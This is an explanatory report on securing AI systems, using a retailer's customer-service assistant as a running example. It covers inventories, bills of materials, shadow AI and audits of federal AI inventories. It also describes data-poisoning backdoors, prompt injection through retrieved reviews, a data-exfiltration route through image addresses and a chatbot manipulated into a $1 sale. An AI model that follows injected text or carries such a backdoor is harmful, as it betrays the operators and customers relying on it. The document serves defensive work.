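# Security controls for AI systems before and after deployment: asset inventory, training data protection and detection of manipulated behaviour

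## What AI systems are made of and how their behaviour can be manipulated

AI security is the branch of computer security that protects AI systems against theft, disruption and tampering. Most of the work is the same as for any other software, since AI systems run on ordinary servers protected by passwords. Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, but an AI system's behaviour also depends on the examples its model learned from, the instructions its operator wrote for it, and the documents it receives along with a question. Someone who can change this data can change what the system does without changing its program code.

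### The parts of a customer-service assistant

An online retailer, for example, might have a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant is built around a language model, a file of billions of numbers (called weights or parameters) that software uses to compute a reply to the text it receives. Training means adjusting those numbers against examples until the replies are useful. The retailer started with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case several thousand past conversations between customers and staff.

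The system has several parts besides the model. A system prompt sets the tone and limits refunds to £100. The software places these standing instructions before every conversation. The returns policy and product manuals are in a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches at run time for text to give the model. A memory keeps notes on returning customers. The model can also call two functions, known as tools, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund.

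To build the retrieval store, the software collects documents, splits them into passages and indexes them for search. When a customer asks about a broken kettle, the software fetches the passages closest to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers using both the question and the passages. The customer sees only the question and the reply. The *AI Security Overview* from the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project of the software-security foundation OWASP, therefore treats retrieval as a second input channel that users mostly cannot see.

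All of these parts are AI assets. An AI asset is anything an AI system depends on that an attacker could alter or the organisation could lose, including the accounts and machines involved. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* adds some easily overlooked assets, such as test data and engineers' notes on their experiments. An inventory is the record an organisation maintains of its AI assets, their owners and their uses. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of one system's components and where each came from. The provenance of a model or dataset is its origin and what people have since done to it.

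The assistant passes through six stages. The retailer collects the conversations, trains the model on them, tests the result, releases it, operates it and occasionally updates it, which starts much of the cycle again. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, has four stages, while the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has five phases and acknowledges that international frameworks share no consistent view. How the stages are divided matters less than the return to earlier stages after a change, because a new model, a reworded prompt or an added document source can each invalidate earlier test results. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises organisations to version these parts together and retest after a change.

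### Five places where someone can change its behaviour

**Training data.** Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The retailer is exposed to it because customers wrote half of every conversation in its dataset. A poisoner may want a general effect, such as worse answers about one brand, or a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or condition. For example, the assistant might learn to approve any refund when a message contains a certain odd order reference. It would handle every other message normally, so a test without that reference would find nothing. Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A few hundred poisoned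 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

**The model file.** An attacker can also tamper with the model's weights directly, without touching the training data. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes tampering that happens before the organisation obtains the model, inside its development environment, and on the server where the finished model runs. Hashes and digital signatures are standard tools for detecting such changes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature cryptographically shows who vouched for a file and that it has not changed since. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes for the model components they pass on. A matching hash shows that the retailer has the file its publisher released, but not that the file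 was free of backdoors.

**System prompt or configuration.** Anyone with the right administrator account can change "£100" to "£1,000" in the system prompt. The change requires no knowledge of machine learning, takes effect immediately and doesn't alter the model file's hash. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration. Such a log is inexpensive, but it helps only if somebody reads it and the attacker cannot edit it.

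**Retrieved documents and memory.** Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often inside a document, that the model treats as an instruction. If the retailer's document store includes product reviews, a reviewer can write an instruction to the assistant that it may follow when a search retrieves the review. The attacker doesn't need to use the assistant. Text can also cause harm without containing an instruction, as when a forged returns policy gives the assistant false information. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that someone who can write directly to the search index can also change what the system retrieves without altering any source document. Memory carries a similar risk because a planted note can be retrieved in later sessions.

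**Live user input.** The attacker types the attack into the conversation. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes how a customer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The effect of such an attack usually ends with the conversation, unless a tool has already acted on the input or the system has stored it in memory.

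The harm a manipulated model can do depends more on its tools than on how the attack reaches it. A manipulated model can exceed the £100 refund limit if the limit is only stated in the system prompt, but not if the refund tool itself rejects larger sums. For data leaks, the OWASP AI Exchange lists three conditions, together called the "lethal trifecta": attacker-controlled text reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The retailer's assistant meets the first two when it reads reviews and looks up orders. A reply that displays an image from an outside web address could meet the third, because the address can carry the stolen data.

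### Manipulation, drift and ordinary faults

A chatbot can give strange answers without an attacker's involvement. CoSAI compares the dealership case with one in which an airline's chatbot, which nobody had manipulated, described a bereavement policy that contradicted the real one. The customer relied on it, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay $812.02. The two transcripts would look much the same to a manager who read them without context, since in both a company's chatbot offers terms that the company never approved.

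Another possibility is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or outputs that may be unintended. If the retailer starts selling furniture, customers will ask about delivery slots and missing screws, and a model fine-tuned on conversations about kettles will answer less well each month. If refunds rise by a third in one week, the cause could be a poisoned document, a faulty batch of kettles or a programming error in the refund tool.

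ETSI implicitly accepts this point by treating these causes together. It recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour over time, and gives data drift and data poisoning as examples of causes. The logs can show that something changed, but to find out what, the retailer also needs records of which passages the assistant retrieved for each answer, when somebody last edited the system prompt, and whether the model file's hash is unchanged. A change that affects only a few accounts and profits their owners is better, though not conclusive, evidence of an attacker than a change that affects everyone.

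Uncertainty about causes also makes alerts time-consuming to handle. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a detector monitoring an assistant with 10,000 honest conversations a day would raise 100 false alarms a day, which someone has to review.

### Why the controls depend on one another

A baseline is a stored record of how a trusted version of the system behaved, kept for later comparison. The retailer can compare the live assistant against it using canary prompts, which are fixed test inputs sent at intervals to see whether the answers change. If the downloaded model already contained a backdoor when the retailer recorded the baseline, the canary answers will match for years and the compromised model will appear normal. Similarly, a hash computed after someone tampered with a file will not reveal that tampering. ETSI recommends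 that operators be able to restore a "known good state", which also depends on the checks made before the copy was saved.

An inventory comes even earlier. Shadow AI means AI tools in use that the organisation has not approved or recorded. If the retailer's marketing team has connected a second chatbot to the customer database without approval, that chatbot has no baseline, no log that the security team reads and probably no owner. CoSAI traces the problem to gaps between security staff, business units and vendors, where no single group watches for such use or owns the risk. The OWASP AI Exchange puts an inventory first in its "bare minimum" for AI governance, which seems right because an organisation can't apply its other controls to systems it doesn't know it has.

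Developers need to make some records well before a problem appears. The UK government expects them to discover poisoned public data after training, if at all. Its code therefore asks them to record at least the source of the data and when they obtained it, so that they can check a later report of poisoning against what they used. Logs need protection for a similar reason, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for log data. RAND's life-cycle guidance places 11 of its 15 families of controls in all four stages, on the grounds that a gap in any one stage can undermine the entire system.

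### What three kinds of organisation can do

The checks an organisation can run depend on which parts of the AI system it can access. A customer of a hosted model sends text to a supplier and receives text back, but has no access to the weights or training data. An organisation that runs an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data. One that trains or fine-tunes a model also has the data it used to do so. The table shows how the main controls apply in each case.

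| Control | Customer of a hosted model | Runs an open-weight model | Trains or fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory with named owners | Yes | Yes | Yes, including datasets and training runs |
| Check the model file | No; asks the supplier for evidence | Yes, by hash or signature | Yes, for the starting model and its own output |
| Screen training data | No; relies on contract terms | Rarely; relies on the publisher's documentation | Yes, for the data it adds |
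| Test for hidden triggers | Only by sending prompts | By prompts and by examining the weights | As for an open-weight model, and can compare versions before and after training |
| Log changes to prompts and settings | Yes, for its own | Yes | Yes |
| Control and trace retrieved documents | Yes, if it runs the store | Yes | Yes |
| Compare behaviour with a baseline | Yes, though the supplier may change the model | Yes | Yes |
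| Restore a trusted version | Prompts and documents; the model only if the supplier keeps old versions | Yes, from a stored copy | Yes, and can retrain on cleaned data |

The retailer belongs in the right-hand column, but only for its own conversations. It knows no more about the original open-weight model's training data than anyone else who downloaded the model. If it also buys a hosted translation service, it belongs in the left-hand column for that service. A single label for the whole product would be wrong for some components, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording responsibilities for each one.

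A customer of a hosted model must ask the provider to apply the controls it cannot apply itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends that customers read the provider's audit reports for gaps that matter to their own use, check whether the provider fixed serious findings, and watch for deviations from expected behaviour. These checks may not give much assurance, since providers tend not to be open about their security measures, according to the OWASP AI Exchange. Hosting still has advantages, because a large provider may guard its servers better than the customer can, and an organisation that runs its own model must itself stop intruders from altering it.

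When several parties control an AI system, they also share responsibility for its failures. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating each client's processes from those of other clients. The application developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and preparing a response beforehand. The retailer built and deployed its assistant, so it would be at least both the application developer and the deploying organisation.

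### How far the published control lists agree

Several bodies have published lists of such controls, all of which include inventory, supply-chain checks, testing and monitoring. This agreement is weaker evidence for the controls than it seems, because the lists share sources. The UK government wrote its code intending to submit it to ETSI, whose standard has the same 13 principles. Both cite OWASP's work throughout, and RAND ranked its controls by the threats that OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) had listed.

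*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports how many of the 247 control objectives listed by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, are covered by other frameworks. The German government's AIC4 catalogue for AI cloud services fully covers 210 of them (85%), the management standard ISO 42001 covers 145 (59%), and the American NIST risk frameworks cover 18 (7%). The low figures mostly reflect differences of purpose. NIST describes how to manage risk and leaves data-centre security to other documents. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, does not cover 104 of the objectives at all, but 97 of those are general matters, such as physical security, that it deliberately leaves to other standards. The other seven are real differences in AI coverage, including safe formats for model files and a bill of materials for services.

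Zeltser complains in *Making Sense of Security for AI* that each existing framework covers one part of the work, and the counts support this. The counts don't measure effectiveness, though, since two lists can include the same control even if it does little. RAND comes closest to ranking controls by benefit, but it computed its order from a weighted sum of the threats each control addresses, and offers the result as a starting point for organisations whose risks may differ.

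## Finding and recording the AI systems an organisation uses

The retailer's developers know about the customer-service assistant they built, but they may not know about the marketing team's chatbot, a transcription service that a manager pays for with a company card, or a "summarise" button that an update added to the accounting software. To find such systems, an organisation can ask its staff and search records it already keeps for other purposes. Each method misses some systems, so building an inventory usually takes several methods.

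### Seven ways to find AI systems

One method is to examine network traffic. When someone opens a chatbot, their computer looks up the service's address and connects to it, and the company's network equipment can log both steps. The security team compares the logs with a list of known AI services to learn which machines contacted which service and how much data they sent. The team will miss phones on mobile networks, models that run entirely on company computers, and any service that isn't on the list. It will also struggle to separate approved from unapproved use of the same chatbot, because a personal account and a company account usually connect to the same address.

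Developers' projects are more likely to show up in cloud accounts and bills. A cloud provider charges separately for hosted models and for the specialised processors that AI uses, and its records usually show who created each one. But an ordinary rented server used for an AI experiment looks like any other server, and an account that a developer opened with a personal card doesn't appear on the company's bill.

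A code scan searches the company's programs for AI service addresses, model names, access keys and dependencies (ready-made packages that a program relies on). It would find the retailer's assistant and probably show which model it uses. It would miss a script on an analyst's laptop and any purchased product that comes without its source code. Some of the code it finds will be from abandoned experiments, so someone has to check whether it is still being used.

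Many companies manage staff machines with software that lists the programs and browser extensions on each one. This is often the best way to find AI coding tools and models that run locally, which may produce no bill and little network traffic. Zeltser's matrix of AI assets groups these tools with their plugins, system prompts and configuration settings, because those affect what a tool can do. The software's list won't include chatbots that staff use through an ordinary web page, or anything on personal devices.

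Online tools often ask users to sign in with their work account and grant access to their email, calendar or files. The company's email or identity system records each permission, including which user granted it and what data it covers. Administrators can use these records to see which data a tool can access, which invoices and traffic logs would not show. But the records do not cover text that staff paste into a chatbot by hand, and an app's name may not reveal that it uses AI.

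Purchase records include contracts, invoices and expense claims, but they can't reveal free tools. Procurement officials at the US tax authority, the IRS, told Congress's audit office, GAO, that contracts tend to describe the result a buyer wants and not the technology behind it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, reports that officials did not know that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. The IRS had tried searching contracts for keywords, but its procurement staff had not asked the AI governance team which words to look for. An official who tested the searches still considered them feasible.

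A staff survey can cover personal phones and free accounts, and it is the easiest way to learn what people use a tool for. The OWASP AI Exchange includes one in its suggested first round of AI governance, with questions about current use, ideas, concerns and expertise. A survey is useful for starting an inventory but unreliable for checking one, because staff may not know that a product contains AI or may not want to admit to using an unapproved tool. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the US Agriculture Department's inspector general, concluded that nobody could verify the department's inventory because it relied solely on annual self-reporting.

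### Agents and features that arrive in updates

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools, with limited supervision. A search for models can miss a new agent, because the agent may use a hosted model that is already in the inventory. The accounts and permissions it acts with distinguish it. Zeltser therefore treats agent identities as a separate class of asset. This class includes agents' keys, service accounts and permissions, and the chains through which one agent passes authority to another.

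To find agents, the security team can list every account and access key that doesn't belong to a person. For each one, the team finds out which program uses it, who created it, what it permits and when it was last used. The retailer would find the account its assistant uses to issue refunds, and perhaps a forgotten key from an early trial. This search won't find an agent that an employee runs on a laptop under their own login, because the logs attribute the agent's actions to the employee. The list of software on staff machines is more useful for finding these agents. The record should also name the outside tools an agent connects to, since whoever controls a tool can choose the text it returns to the model.

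AI features inside existing software are difficult to find because a supplier may add one, such as a meeting summariser, without a new contract, installation or web address. Administrators can check the product's settings and release notes for such features, and the organisation can require suppliers to give notice in its contracts. The White House budget office, OMB, has told federal agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate. After its inspector general's report, the Agriculture Department agreed to add an AI checklist to all IT purchases. It also promised a process for reviewing systems it has already authorised, which matters more for features that arrive in an update.

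### What a useful record contains

An inventory entry has to tell a stranger who is responsible for a system and how much damage it could do. An entry for the retailer's assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | AI-001, in operation |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions about orders and returns, and issues refunds |
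| Model and version | Open-weight model, third fine-tuned version; system prompt version 12 |
| Data it can reach | Product manuals, returns policy, customer reviews, notes on returning customers, all order records |
| Actions it can take | Look up any order; issue a refund of any size (only the system prompt sets the £100 limit) |
| Credentials | One service account, which both tools use |
| Supplier | The retailer's own developers; the publisher of the original model; a cloud provider for the servers |
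| Date last checked | 1 December 2026 |

The data and actions fields should describe what the system's permissions allow, even if its designers intended a narrower use. In this example, filling in the form has exposed two weaknesses. The refund tool accepts any amount, and the assistant can look up every customer's orders. A full list of components would make the entry unwieldy, so it belongs in the AI bill of materials.

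A system with several uses may need more than one entry. An IRS model selected tax returns for research audits, and two other business units later used it to choose returns for enforcement. The agency recorded all three uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO thought that each use needed its own entry, since the risks and start dates could differ. For security purposes GAO's view seems better, at least where the owner, data or permitted actions differ, because a single entry would need two answers in the same field. A permanent identifier also helps. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some agencies' entries have none, which makes it difficult to follow a system from one year to the next.

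Organisations also have to decide whether to accept incomplete entries. IRS officials accepted them after staff cuts in 2025, reasoning that a name, a contact and a business unit were better than no entry. That is sensible when a system is first discovered, but only if somebody completes the record later, and the IRS had suspended the reviews that might have ensured this.

### Sorting and updating the records

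An organisation with a hundred AI systems can't examine them all closely, so it ranks them by the consequences of failure. OMB classes a federal system as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect, for example on someone's access to housing, credit or employment. This test covers harm to the people a decision affects, but a security team also needs to ask what an attacker could do with the system's data and permissions, and whether the organisation could reverse the damage. The retailer's assistant would rank high because it can send money and read personal data. A tool that drafts product descriptions for a person to check would rank low, unless it also had access to the customer database.

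The ranking determines how often to check a system. Under the UK government's code for AI security, many things should happen "regularly". Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* interprets this as ranging from continuous or weekly action for high risks to quarterly or annual action for lower ones. The retailer might compare the assistant's actual permissions with its record every week and review the product-description tool once a year.

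Some events should prompt an inventory update before the next review. IRS policy requires one when a system's name, purpose, status, risks or benefits change. For security, organisations should also update the inventory when a system gets a new model version, system prompt, data source or tool, when its permissions widen, when its owner leaves, and when a supplier announces a new AI feature. Updates are more reliable when they are part of the process for making the change. The retailer could, for instance, set up its release process to reject any version of the assistant that doesn't match an inventory entry. Organisations should also update the inventory when they retire a system, because its access key may continue to work until someone cancels it.

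### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between the results of two search methods gives a rough idea of how many systems both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. Suppose a review of app permissions finds 60 AI systems and a staff survey finds 50, with 30 systems on both lists. Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different systems.

The survey found 30 of the 60 systems on the permissions list, or half of them. If it also found half of all the systems in the organisation, then its 50 finds imply a total of about 100:

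total ≈ 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

About 20 systems would remain undiscovered. This estimate changes considerably with the overlap between the lists. If 25 systems were on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, with 35 undiscovered. If 35 were on both, the estimated total would be about 86, with about 11 undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. This is often false. Suppose staff also use 40 chatbots on their own phones, without connecting them to a work account, and don't mention them in the survey. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 140 and 60 systems are missing. The estimate is also too low when well-known systems tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, because the large overlap makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

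The estimate can also be too high. A code scan and a review of app permissions look for such different things that they may find few of the same systems even if each is thorough, which inflates the estimate. The same happens if one system appears under different names on the two lists and nobody matches them. The estimate is therefore most useful for deciding whether to continue searching. If two methods find few of the same systems, the organisation should try a third before it treats its inventory as complete.

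### How accurate real inventories are

The best evidence comes from audits of US federal agencies, which have had to list their uses of AI for several years. The IRS inventory grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO found that 62 entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online.

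The IRS often added AI systems to its inventory late. Work on 43 of them had begun before August 2022, when the agency first published a list, but it did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. One tool, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, was in development for more than two and a half years before the IRS listed it. Officials blamed changing requirements and the time it took to tell staff about them.

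The Agriculture Department had a more serious security gap, because it had not connected its AI inventory to the process that applies security controls. The inventory listed 82 AI use cases in operation, but USDA OIG found that 73 of them had started without an authorisation to operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks. The same 73 were missing from the department's security tracking tool. Two of the other nine were in the tool but lacked required documents.

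GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Small Business Administration officials could not explain why the agency had published no inventory before March 2026, citing missing documents and staff turnover. The agency had an internal list of 21 use cases from 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. An earlier government-wide GAO audit, covering the 2022 fiscal year, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Two inventories included items that turned out not to be AI.

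Poor records also occur outside AI. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2026) found incomplete and outdated entries in the department's general inventory of computer systems, although most of the faults were minor. None of these audits gives the share of AI systems missing from an inventory. GAO found omissions at the IRS by reading documents and interviewing officials, which can show that gaps exist but not how many there are.

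Government-wide totals need similar caution. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of over 2,100. The 2025 figure leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and about 9% of the entries are for retired systems, as FedScoop notes. Part of any increase may come from agencies recording older systems late, as the IRS did.

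### How common shadow AI is

Evidence on unapproved AI use comes mainly from surveys, many of them by companies that sell technology to employers. The largest survey described here is by the computer maker Lenovo, which questioned 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. All worked for organisations with at least 1,000 staff, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives a similar figure of 27% for government professionals.

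Other surveys found much higher figures. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees in which 59% used AI tools that their companies had not formally approved. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees in which 76% used AI tools for work that they had found themselves. The second survey's question is broader, since an employer may allow staff to choose their own tools. Because the surveys differ in their questions and samples, they support the claim that shadow AI is common but not any particular percentage.

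Managers may underestimate unapproved AI use. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey of 292 executives and a group of office workers, 90% of the executives were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools were in use, while 52% of the office workers admitted to using tools without approval, often through personal accounts. Okta sells software for managing accounts, so it benefits from this finding, and the survey did not establish whether the executives' security teams already knew about the tools. All these surveys count people, not systems. If 500 employees use the same two chatbots, the inventory may need only two new entries.

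### Legal duties to keep or register an inventory

In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies, but not private companies, to maintain an inventory of their AI use cases. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, keeps the requirement to update it every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies list most uses individually and report certain widely used commercial products in consolidated form. They may withhold sensitive uses and some research from the public version, which is why 65 of the IRS's 126 use cases were not due for publication.

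The EU's AI Act requires providers, broadly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to register certain systems in an EU database. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

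The European Commission wanted to stop requiring registration of systems that fall within one of the listed fields but that their providers decide pose no significant risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the proposal failed and the final law only reduced the information required. The timing is less clear because the registration article is outside the postponed sections of the Act but relies on the classification rules within them. The duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

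Under these rules, a retailer that buys a recruitment tool would normally leave registration to the provider, and neither the US nor the EU duty would require it to list all the AI it uses. An inventory could still help it show which rules apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. To rely on that exemption, an organisation would need to know when a system entered service and how its design has changed since.

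## Bills of materials for AI systems

The retailer's inventory entry for its assistant has one line for the model and one for the suppliers. That is enough to find the owner when something goes wrong, but not to check whether the assistant contains a file someone has just reported as dangerous. For that, the retailer needs an AI bill of materials, which lists all the assistant's components.

Bills of materials come from manufacturing, where they list the parts of a product. The software industry adopted them because most programs contain packages that other people wrote. When researchers find a flaw in a package, a company with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each program can search the SBOMs to see which programs include that package.

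An ordinary SBOM for the assistant would list its database software and the program that runs the model. It would omit the open-weight model the retailer started from and the conversations it used for fine-tuning, although both shape the assistant's replies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that AI is software, so models and their data belong in SBOMs too, as Friedman and Leiserson recount in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Friedman, who led US government work on SBOMs, and Leiserson want governments eventually to require SBOMs for AI.

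### The G7 agencies' minimum elements

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published an agreed list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. They call it an "SBOM for AI" and intend it to accompany the ordinary software list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts its 50 elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
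| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, date, version and signature, and how the listed components relate |
| System | 9 | The whole AI system: its producer, components, intended use and the data flowing between its parts |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training method, licence and limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence |
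| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

For security, the most useful elements identify a model or dataset exactly and record where it came from. A model hash ties the record to a specific file, which a name can't do reliably because publishers reuse and abbreviate names. The record also includes the hash algorithm, so that a buyer can recompute the hash. If the record's author has no access to the file, as with a hosted model, the G7 guidance is to enter "unknown".

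A model's lineage is the earlier models it derives from, such as the model it was fine-tuned from or, in distillation, the model whose answers it was trained on. The G7 list has no separate element for lineage, which is instead part of the model description and may be written in ordinary prose. The metadata cluster also has an element for stating that one component derives largely from another. This relationship element is much better for tracing lineage, because a program can follow a link between two identifiers but may misread a sentence.

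Dataset provenance covers who created the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. For the retailer's conversations, this entry would show that members of the public wrote half of the text. A dataset hash can be harder to maintain than a model hash. Friedman and Leiserson note that hashing is difficult for very large datasets and for document collections in shared storage. The retailer could hash its fine-tuning data once, but it would need a new hash for its retrieval store whenever someone edited a document.

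The elements are voluntary, and the G7 document creates no legal requirements. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list nobody has to follow can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently.

The working group considered including an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions by itself. It decided against this, noting that countries may deal with the subject differently, but accepted that the information could help people judge how much damage a compromised system might do. Under the published list, the retailer's record would include the refund tool as a component but might not show whether a person approves each refund. The inventory therefore still needs its own field for the actions a system can take.

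### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list does not specify a file format. The two most common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. OWASP created CycloneDX, and the standards body Ecma International adopted it as ECMA-424. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX. An earlier version of SPDX became an ISO standard in 2021, and version 3.0 added fields for AI in April 2024.

CycloneDX treats a model as another component, much like a software package, and attaches its licence, documentation and links. SPDX divides its fields into profiles by subject, including one for models and one for datasets, which organisations can use together or separately. Both formats can represent lineage. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes their core capabilities as comparable, although the paper is an account of building the SPDX extension. The better choice for the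 retailer is probably whichever format its suppliers and security tools already use.

The SPDX working group considered 103 fields and kept 36. It made five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, choosing those that real projects were most likely to be able to fill in. It put off fields for configuration and deployment and has proposed them for version 3.1. A system prompt therefore has no obvious place in an SPDX 3.0 record, and the G7 list has no element for one either. The retailer could list its prompt as a system component, with a version number and a hash.

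### A record for the retailer's assistant

A shortened record for the assistant, using the G7 elements, might look like this:

| Cluster | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author and date | The retailer's developers, 1 December 2026; signed |
| System | Components | Assistant model, search model, retrieval store, memory, order-lookup tool, refund tool, system prompt version 12 |
| Models | Name and version | Assistant model, version 3 |
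| Models | Hash and algorithm | 9f2c…e41b, SHA-256 |
| Models | Lineage | Fine-tuned from assistant model, version 2 (hash 41d7…08ac) |
| Datasets | Name and hash | Customer conversations, third set; c05e…77f9 |
| Datasets | Provenance | Exported from the retailer's support system; staff removed names and addresses |
| Datasets | Original model's training data | Unknown; the publisher has not disclosed it |
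| Infrastructure | Software | See the attached SBOM |

The search model converts passages into numbers so that the system can find the passages closest to a question. The bill of materials should include the model's version because the search index works only with the model that produced it. According to Business Today's *AI’s Weakest Link*, replacing the search model without rebuilding the index produces no error message, but the answers gradually get worse.

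### Tracing a compromised base model

Suppose the retailer originally built its assistant on version 1.1 of an open-weight model called Base-8B. Researchers then discover a backdoor in that version and publish the hash of the affected file. The retailer searches its records for the hash and finds the original download and a prototype that uses the file unchanged. The search misses the live assistant because fine-tuning changed the model's weights and therefore its hash.

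The retailer next searches for every model whose record lists Base-8B 1.1 as its parent. It finds version 1 of the assistant's model and a separate model that drafts product descriptions. It then searches for models descended from those two and finds version 2 of the assistant's model, then version 3. Once a search finds no more models, the retailer checks which of its systems contain any of the models it has found. The inventory lists the owners and permissions of those systems, and the retailer deals with the assistant first because that system can issue refunds.

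This method fails if a single link is missing. If nobody had recorded the parent of version 2, the search would have stopped at version 1, and the live assistant would have appeared unaffected. Developers can also merge the weights of different models, and the merged model's record then needs a link to each parent.

The retailer also has to track systems for which the search is inconclusive. Its hosted translation service may descend from Base-8B, but the supplier has disclosed nothing about the model's origins. If the parent field is marked "unknown", the retailer knows to ask the supplier, whereas a blank field could mean that the model has no parent or that somebody forgot to enter it. Friedman and Leiserson recommend documenting such gaps as "known unknowns".

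The trace identifies models that may contain the backdoor. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor or left it intact, so the retailer would still have to test each model. The retailer can run the same search from a dataset found to contain poisoned examples, using the dataset hash to check whether it used the affected copy.

### How much real records contain

The largest measurement of these records is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). It started with 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. An OWASP tool generated a CycloneDX record for each model from whatever information its page and files contained, then scored the record's completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

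The tool divides fields into five categories with fixed weights. In each category, it multiplies the weight by the share of fields that have an entry. It then adds the results and applies a penalty for missing information:

score = (sum of weight × fields present / total fields) × penalty factor

Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more by 20%. Five or more missing fields of the next rank, called important, reduce it by 5%, and a record can receive both kinds of penalty. The study's averages produce the following points before any penalty:

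| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.0 |

The mean score of 54.31 is about 5% below this total, so most of the records probably received the smaller penalty.

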